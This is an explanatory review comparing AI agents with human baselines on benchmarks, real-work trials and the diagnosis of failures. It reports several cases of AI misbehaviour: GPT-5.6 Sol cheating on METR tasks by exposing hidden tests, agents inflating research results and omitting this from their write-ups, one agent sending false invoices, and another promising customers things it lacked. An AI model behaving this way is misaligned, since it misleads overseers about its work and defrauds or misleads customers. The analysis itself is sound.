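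Reports should also record later corrections. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's adapter result at the highest reasoning setting, and the published figure is close to the 99.9% adapter result at a lower setting. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five other figures in the post after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, told Fortune that scores often move in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

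## Comparing agents with people

Calling an agent brittle usually implies a comparison with people, because a change counts as small if a clerk or a programmer would supposedly cope with it easily. People do learn some new tasks with very little practice, but experiments going back to the 1940s show that small changes can trip them up too. Even so, writers on AI often claim that human intelligence is flexible, resilient and general, while machine intelligence is brittle.

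### Two hours of Frostbite against 924

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made the best-known case for human flexibility in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argue that people learn how objects, causes and other people's goals work, and then use that knowledge for tasks they have never practised.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the Atari game Frostbite as its main example. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After about 924 hours of play, DeepMind's DQN network scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. A later network reached 96% of the tester's score, but it was below 2% after five hours of play and at 8% after 100 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of video and matched the tester after 15 to 20 minutes of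 practice.

Lake and colleagues also point out that someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN would need retraining for each new goal. They also expected changes in the colour or appearance of the objects to ruin its play.

The people compared with DQN were one professional and two researchers, all adults who already knew about ice, jumping and video games, while DQN started with no prior knowledge. Lake and colleagues accept this and propose giving machines similar starting knowledge. The example shows that people need far less practice at Frostbite, but not how they would do if their prior knowledge stopped helping.

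### A game redrawn so that nothing looks familiar

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout, the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

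| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders become plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects swap meanings: enemies look like coins, ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys that hide which ones matter | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
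| All of these clues hidden | About 20 | About 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Unlike a paraphrase, these changes alter the information available to the player. A player can infer what to do from a picture of a key, so replacing it with a block removes information, and drawing an enemy as a coin gives false information. The results are closer to those of agents with missing or false tool descriptions. In both cases, the player or agent does worse because it relied on a clue that is usually reliable.

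Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning network on a smaller game. It needed about 4 million key presses whether or not the game was redrawn. People needed about 3,000 for the original and 6,500 for the redrawn version, which was still about 600 times fewer than the network needed. The network slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long.

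The network learned each version from scratch, so it was never tested on a change to a game it had already learned. Its results therefore don't show that it was more robust. The raised paddle in Breakout was a harder test, because that network had trained only on the standard game.

Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in view and hid rewards elsewhere. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

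### Habits, wording and changed rules

People also stick to methods that have stopped being useful. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a set amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it into the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with the same solution, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler.

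About 83% of those who had practised used the long method on problems like this, compared with fewer than 1% of a control group that had not practised. On a later problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only the simple method works. About 64% of the practised group failed this problem, compared with 5% of the control group. Writing "Don't be blind" on the answer sheet beforehand reduced the effect but did not remove it. Similarly, a warning about faulty tools only partly helped agents in the ToolMaze tests.

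Wording can change people's choices too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the same options worded as deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group preferred the certain option.

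This experiment is close to a paraphrase test and has the same weakness, which is that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so some readers may have understood it as "at least 200". The question also has no correct answer, so the experiment shows inconsistency, not a loss of performance. The task is also much less clear than that of an airline clerk who reads "put me on a later plane".

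Healthy adults have less trouble with changed rules when the feedback is clear. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person places cards under four reference cards and hears only "right" or "wrong". The hidden rule is to match by colour, shape or number. In the standard version, the tester changes the rule without warning after ten correct cards in a row, and the test ends after six completed rules or 128 cards. Healthy adults usually complete most or all of the six, although they place some cards by the old rule after each change. At least one such error is unavoidable, because they can't know the rule has changed until the tester calls a card wrong. People with damage to the frontal lobes often keep following the old rule despite repeated correction.

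In Ye's version for agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept using a broken group of tools, which looks similar to those patients' errors. But the scores aren't comparable, because people who sort cards know that finding the rule is the whole task, while Ye's agents were arranging meetings and had to notice the problem along the way.

### What "human level" means on ARC-AGI-3

The headline claim that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3 is true because of how ARC Prize chose the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, seeing it for the first time, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their own.

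An individual usually scores well below 100%. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) completed the whole game. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

People's results on ARC-AGI-1 show the same gap between what at least one person can solve and what the average person solves. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people on the benchmark's 800 public puzzles. In an earlier version of the study (2024), people averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were each solved by at least one person within three attempts.

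The 42% figure may understate what people could do on ARC-AGI-3 if they tried harder. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes per game. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but milder cases probably remain in the data.

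#### The baseline leaves out people who failed

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they took, and uses the "upper median" player's action count as the human baseline for that level. If ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions, the baseline is 50, because the rule takes the higher of the two middle counts when an even number of people complete the level.

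The six people who failed have no effect on the baseline. The players who reach later levels are also likely to be stronger, since weaker ones have already dropped out. A score of 100% therefore means completing every level of every game about as efficiently as a typical successful player, which few people would manage. The forum critic momom2 objects that the foundation set human performance at 100% without calculating the average human score.

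OpenAI has since estimated from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The company had an interest in a low human score and doesn't show its calculation, but the figure is plausible. If 42% of attempts completed the game, many with some wasted moves, and the rest earned partial credit, the average would probably be near 50%.

Even with OpenAI's memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same public games, below the average tester. The best current models would probably beat the average tester, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the harder semi-private games.

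### Fewer moves than the median player

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The details of ARC Prize's analysis show that the 96% comes from the Provider Adapter harness at the highest reasoning setting, though the summary omits the harness. The figure can't apply to all levels in the Standard harness, because beating the baseline on 96% of them would give a score above 90%, and Astra scored 62.7%.

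The adapter is arguably the fairer setup for this comparison. People had no code or notepad, but they could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, as a model can with the adapter.

Pay is a bigger problem for the comparison. Participants earned $5 for completing a game, however many moves they took, and their sessions were timed. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out, so people had good reason to use extra moves to save time. Astra had no time pressure and could reason at length before each move. Part of the 51.7% may therefore reflect different incentives. Paying a new group of people for each move they saved would show how much.

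Counting only moves also leaves out the cost of reasoning. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's run in the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus the bonus.

Even with these reservations, the result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that models might learn to finish the games but would still need much more exploration than people.

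### AutumnBench: exploring first, answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separated learning a world from acting in it. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. The player explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no score, and then faces one of three tasks:

- choosing the correct contents for a hidden part of the final screen, from six options
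- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- reaching a target arrangement without being able to start again

The team tested 517 people. The human score was 90.2%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models originally tested, scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the team added later, scored 39.9%. Opus did worst at noticing a changed rule (19.8%) and best at reaching a target (55.8%).

#### Why 90.2% is not an average person's score

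Twenty people attempted each problem, and the team used the 80th-percentile result as the human score, arguing that low scores from online participants often reflect a lack of effort. Using the 80th percentile greatly raises the human score. On a problem with only right and wrong answers, the human score is 1 if at least five of the 20 people get it right. If everyone had a 50% chance of solving each such problem, the combined human score would be about 99%.

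Luck can also raise the human score. On the task with six options, 20 people guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of producing at least five correct answers, which is enough for a perfect human score, but each model had only one attempt at each problem. The real gap between Opus 4.6 and an average person is therefore probably much smaller than 50 points, though the published comparison isn't enough to calculate it.

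The displays differed too. People watched coloured graphics that updated three to eight times a second, while models read grids of colour names with no time limit.

#### How people and models explored

The records of exploration are more informative than the scores. People often reset a world and then repeated a similar series of actions, as an experimenter would to check a result. On a measure of how much of the sequence was repeated after a reset, people averaged 0.637 out of 1 and the models averaged between 0.188 and 0.360. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Waiting to see what happens was also a normal part of people's exploration, but the models rarely did it.

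Models often kept to a rule they had inferred even when the test showed something different. Luchins's participants behaved similarly, as did the agents that stuck with an early guess in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game.

The AutumnBench results are a poor guide to current models, because the models tested are old and ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen a lot since Opus 4.6.

### Learning a board game over many hours

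A newer comparison tests learning over days instead of minutes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a little-known card-based board game with 21 objectives. A player normally gets ten playthroughs, and the score is the better of the last two. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compared leading models with one expert, who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. When the test came out in July 2026, the models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They took too much damage in each round and kept building similar decks of cards, although most of their playthroughs were meant for experimenting.

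Epoch then ran a proper human baseline. It recruited 15 people and kept the results of 13, who used the same game engine and had almost the same information as the models. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person.

Astra achieved this partly by finding an unusually strong card. According to Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and a colleague, it got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting that card. The best human player had used it too. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player avoid much of the planning that the test is meant to measure.

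Models have also begun to learn from practice. To measure this, Epoch compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do well immediately. In one setup, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with more practice, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch can't make people forget the game and start again, so it compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. That could exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew that the early playthroughs didn't count.

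The thirteen people were recruited through the researchers' personal and professional networks, so they don't represent people in general, and some had played the game before. But they had a reason to try hard and enough time to learn, which makes them a better comparison than strangers who give up on a puzzle after six minutes.

### The missing human control group

Most perturbation studies have no comparison of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues reworded requests, Xu and colleagues removed or falsified information, Mahmud and colleagues rewrote code, and Zhu and colleagues made tools fail, but all four studies compared agents only with other agents. Romanou and colleagues had experts judge whether altered questions kept their meaning, but that doesn't show how often people would answer them correctly. Blüml and colleagues are an exception because they tested both people and networks on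 simplified Atari games.

The lack of human results matters most where people might also make mistakes, such as when a banking document contains a plausible wrong number or a reworded request is slightly less clear than the original.

The missing experiment could use the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. People would do the agent's job, following the same written policy and using the same tools through a simple form. Each person would handle eight tasks, four in the original wording and four reworded. Nobody would see both versions of a task, since they might remember the answer. Agents would attempt both versions of each task, and the same program would grade people and agents.

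The useful measure is the agents' drop in score minus the people's drop. If rewording lowered agents' scores by ten percentage points and people's by eight, most of the agents' drop would come from the new wording being harder for anyone. If only the agents' scores fell, it would be fair to call the agents brittle.

About 100 people would be enough for a first estimate, since they would make about 400 attempts at each version. If they succeeded 80% of the time with the original wording and 70% with the new one, the standard error of their drop would be

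√[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 400] ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. The true error would be somewhat larger, because attempts by the same person or at the same task are not independent.

The experiment should also record time. People playing Dubey and colleagues' redrawn games often still finished but took several times as long, so a success rate alone would have hidden most of the effect. Professional clerks and beginners should form separate groups, because experienced clerks may be more likely to follow a routine without noticing a change, as Luchins's practised group did.

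### How much experience each side needs

The Frostbite comparison no longer describes the best agents. DQN needed hundreds of times more practice than a person and still did worse. Astra learned small, unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as the median successful human player. The goal of an agent built on a language model is also easier to change. A user can tell it to aim for the lowest score, though it may not follow the instruction well.

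The contrast is still very large if the count includes what a system learned beforehand. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest for training models on little data, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly 100,000 times less. So by Chollet's measure, Astra's efficiency inside a game doesn't show that it learns more efficiently overall.

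But children learn from more than words. They spend years seeing, touching and moving things, and evolution may have given them a head start. Dubey and colleagues note that infants as young as two months expect objects to hold together and move as a whole. Hiding the clues that infants learn to use earliest generally hurt adult players most. There is no agreed way to convert these advantages into an amount of text.

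Whether to count an agent's training data depends on the question. A scientist asking how minds learn must count it. An airline pays for training only indirectly, and cares more about how many bookings an agent will mishandle before it adapts to a new system. On that narrower question, the ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers results favour the best current agents over a typical person, at least in games with fixed rules. They are much weaker evidence about resilience, because neither test changes a familiar task and measures how much performance people and agents each lose.

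## Checking whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

Most of the tests described so far use tasks that a program can grade. Much paid work can't be graded that way, because clients judge a design or a report by looking at it, and their briefs often leave things out. The practical test of an agent's generality is whether success on tasks with complete instructions that a program can grade predicts success on this kind of work. The results from 2026 seem to conflict. Agents proved famous mathematical conjectures, but three leading models lost money on all 15 of the small businesses they ran.

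### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

Mazeika and colleagues built the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) from freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent attempts each project in full, and its score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, according to Foundation's Edge, a reader commenting on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

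When the index came out, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Scores on clean benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on the freelance projects. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the corrected airline tasks in τ-bench but, according to Foundation's Edge, only 1.7% on the freelance projects. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter but failed about four in five projects. These gaps don't measure brittleness, because the freelance projects are different tasks and an agent may lack the skill for some of them. Foundation's Edge attributes 45.6% of the early failures to work below professional quality and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

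The rise is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of a 41.3% score on 240 projects is about three percentage points. Whatever held agents back in 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit. But all-or-nothing grading can turn a moderate improvement in an agent's work into a dramatic rise in its score. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client accepts it only if all 20 are right. An agent that gets each part right 83% of the time would satisfy the client on about 2% of projects, while one that gets each part right 96% of the time would do so on 44%.

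The index also has no human control group. It uses the professional's work as the standard, so people score 100% by definition, even though a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. METR fits a curve that can be written as

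chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*]

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. An employer may want more reliability than that. If *k* were 1, the agent would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long.

For most tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time is the geometric mean of the times skilled, paid professionals took when they succeeded. The professionals get the same instructions as the agent and don't know the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore two hours of work for a new hire, and someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

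METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a longer figure, about a working week, from the news site The Information. Both figures are rough because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

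Outside analysts trust the trend in time horizons more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting the people who failed, whom METR's usual method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ARC Prize's human baseline similarly leaves out people who failed.

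Increasing the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

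### When cheating counts as success

A time horizon also depends on what the grader accepts. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

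The same runs gave very different horizons, depending on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The figure changes so much because the suite has few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If a model passes most of the long tasks by cheating, the curve barely falls over the range of the suite and reaches 50% only at a length far beyond the longest task. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours with this suite were unreliable.

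Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but it can also overstate it if some cheating went undetected. Counting cheating as success rewards a skill that is useless in most jobs, since an agent working for an airline, for example, has no hidden answer file to find. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

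### Tasks that are hard to score

METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can grade. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR graded their work as a whole instead of with a program.

The November report therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to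 estimate how fast models are improving at them.

OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the jobs its own employees give to models. The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real internal tasks at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam converted those longer figures from scores on a general capability index, so they are not METR measurements. The tasks also differ in kind, so the ratios are rough, but the conversion alone would be hard to credit for a gap this large.

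Epoch AI, a research group, tested models more directly by giving them tasks from its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. Hong and colleagues graded the models by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but someone would still have had to reject or revise their work. Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on text length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

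*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round in which none of the six models tried met the employee standard. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

### Proofs of conjectures that nobody had proved

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with helping to solve long-open problems, and AI systems then proved several famous conjectures in autumn 2026. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a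 completely new construction.

Contamination can't explain these successes, because no proof existed for the training data to include. Models did learn existing techniques from the literature, as human mathematicians do. The successes also aren't limited to one narrow kind of problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, and found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

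This is good evidence of generality within mathematics, but it doesn't establish that the same systems can handle work where nobody can write down in advance what counts as success.

### Rediscovering an unseen training method

AI research falls between mathematics and ordinary office work, because experiments give a score but the score is noisy and expensive to obtain. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a better way of training language models. Their goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

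On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method also slowed training considerably, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Epoch's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all.

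Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of the models tested, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The test covers only one innovation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how agents would do across AI research as a whole.

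### Fifteen businesses, all at a loss

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026) comes closest to unattended work. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) describes the setup. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

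| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. The ranking also heavily rewards caution: an agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Astra came first by spending little on advertising. It applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one asking for a Santa actor who was available in time. Fable sold far more but overspent. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the most of any business in the trial.

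The trial is weak evidence that agents are worse than people at business. No people ran businesses under the same rules, and many would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The closest human comparison is the share of advertisement clicks that led to a purchase, which was 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people. The individual decisions are more informative because they show agents misjudging situations that nobody had turned into a test question. For example, Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have.

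An earlier trial with fewer rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had earned nothing. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had never done.

### Why all of these results can be true

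Software such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof almost perfectly, so a wrong attempt at proving a conjecture wastes only computing time. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The software rejects the failed attempts, so when one succeeds, people see only the correct proof.

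The same arithmetic applies to an agent that runs a business unattended. Suppose the job takes 100 decisions, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. It will do the whole job correctly 0.98^100 of the time, or about 13%. Most real jobs can succeed despite some mistakes, but the agent can't make several attempts and keep only the best, because it can't take back an advertising bill or a false promise to a customer.

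In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. In METR's data on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With repeated attempts and a perfect checker, it would solve about two-thirds of the tasks. It would solve only about a third if it had to succeed every time, which is the standard that pass^k measures. Counting only the successful attempts hides the failures on the mixed tasks, where a small change in wording or formatting could most easily affect the result.

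Selecting the best attempt helps only if the check is reliable. Epoch's agents chose among noisy results and ended up with false improvements, and Sol found ways around the checks in METR's tasks. Judging a business idea takes longer, because customers provide the evidence after the agent has spent the money.

Agents may also be more skilled at checkable work, because developers can train them on it by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Repeating the Remote Labor Index with ten attempts at each project, and having a professional pick the best, would help separate this explanation from selection. A large rise in the score would mean that agents can often do the work but not dependably, while little change would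 mean that they lack the skill.

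## Finding the cause of a drop and reducing it

An airline whose agent starts failing after a software update needs to know the cause before it can choose a repair. The harness may be cutting off data, or the model may never have learned the fare rules, and neither retraining the model nor improving the harness would fix both problems. Either problem can lower the score, but traces and a few extra runs can often distinguish them.

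### Restoring one thing at a time

The tester runs the original and altered versions of each task several times and keeps the tasks that the agent usually solves in their original form and usually fails in their altered form. This removes the tasks that failed by chance. The tester then compares a failed trace with a successful one to find the first step that went wrong, because later errors often follow from it. That step suggests possible causes, which the tester tests by restoring one part of the original setup at a time, such as the wording, the tool's output or the stored history, and checking whether the agent succeeds again.

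Suppose a customer asks an agent for the first flight after 5 p.m. on 4 March, and the airline's new booking system writes dates with the day first and adds extra fields to every record. In the failed traces, the agent first goes wrong when it says there are no evening flights. It may have read 04/03 as 3 April and searched the wrong day, or the longer records may have pushed the evening flights past the point where the harness cuts off long results.

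| Setup | Successes in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Old booking system | 9 |
| New booking system | 2 |
| New system, old date format | 3 |
| New system, full conversation history kept | 2 |
| New system, extra fields removed | 9 |
| New system, higher limit on the length of results | 9 |

With so few runs, the difference between two and three successes could easily be chance, but a difference as large as that between two and nine would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The last two rows show that the new records caused the drop only because the harness cut them off. Raising the limit fixes the problem without retraining.

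Undoing one change at a time can miss a cause when two changes would each break the task on its own, because the task still fails with the other change in place. The tester can instead start from the old system and add one change at a time.

### What 160 replays showed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes trace reading on a larger scale. The foundation examined 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring types of failure.

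In the most common type of failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it to win. The game cd82 requires the player to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified which action turned the container and which dipped it. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as a version of Breakout. In other traces, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. The model would base a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, then use its moves to test that theory. People made similar mistakes in the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew with misleading objects.

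In the third type, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the early success had reinforced the wrong theory, and Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but often didn't commit to any of them. In the game ar25, it identified the central mirror effect but then went back to considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

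#### Which failures came from the harness

OpenAI later found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so some of these failures may have come from memory loss. GPT-5.5's behaviour in ar25 fits that explanation, since a model that can't see its earlier conclusions may well reopen a settled question. Opus's failure in ka59 fits it less well, because Opus carried its mistaken theory from one level to the next. ARC Prize did not replay the same games with the models' memory restored, so nobody can yet attribute any of the three types of failure to the harness.

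The GPT-5.5 traces call for extra caution because they come from a separate run. The model did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize prompted it to describe how it interpreted each game, which may have changed how it played. ARC Prize also does not report how many failures of each type it found.

### Four explanations for brittleness

If the harness passes on everything the agent needs, the cause probably lies in what the model learned. It may have learned a shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the CoinRun agent, which ran right instead of seeking the coin, as a famous case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that a model can exploit a hidden correlation in its training environment even when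 the reward is correct. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to.

Training under one fixed interface is a special case of this. The model may learn to associate a task with particular tool names or data formats. This happened with the fine-tuned model that lost 12% of its accuracy when researchers renamed a ticket-price tool.

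A third possible cause is missing knowledge. For example, an agent that doesn't know that some countries write the day before the month can handle every booking until the date format changes, because the original tasks didn't test that knowledge.

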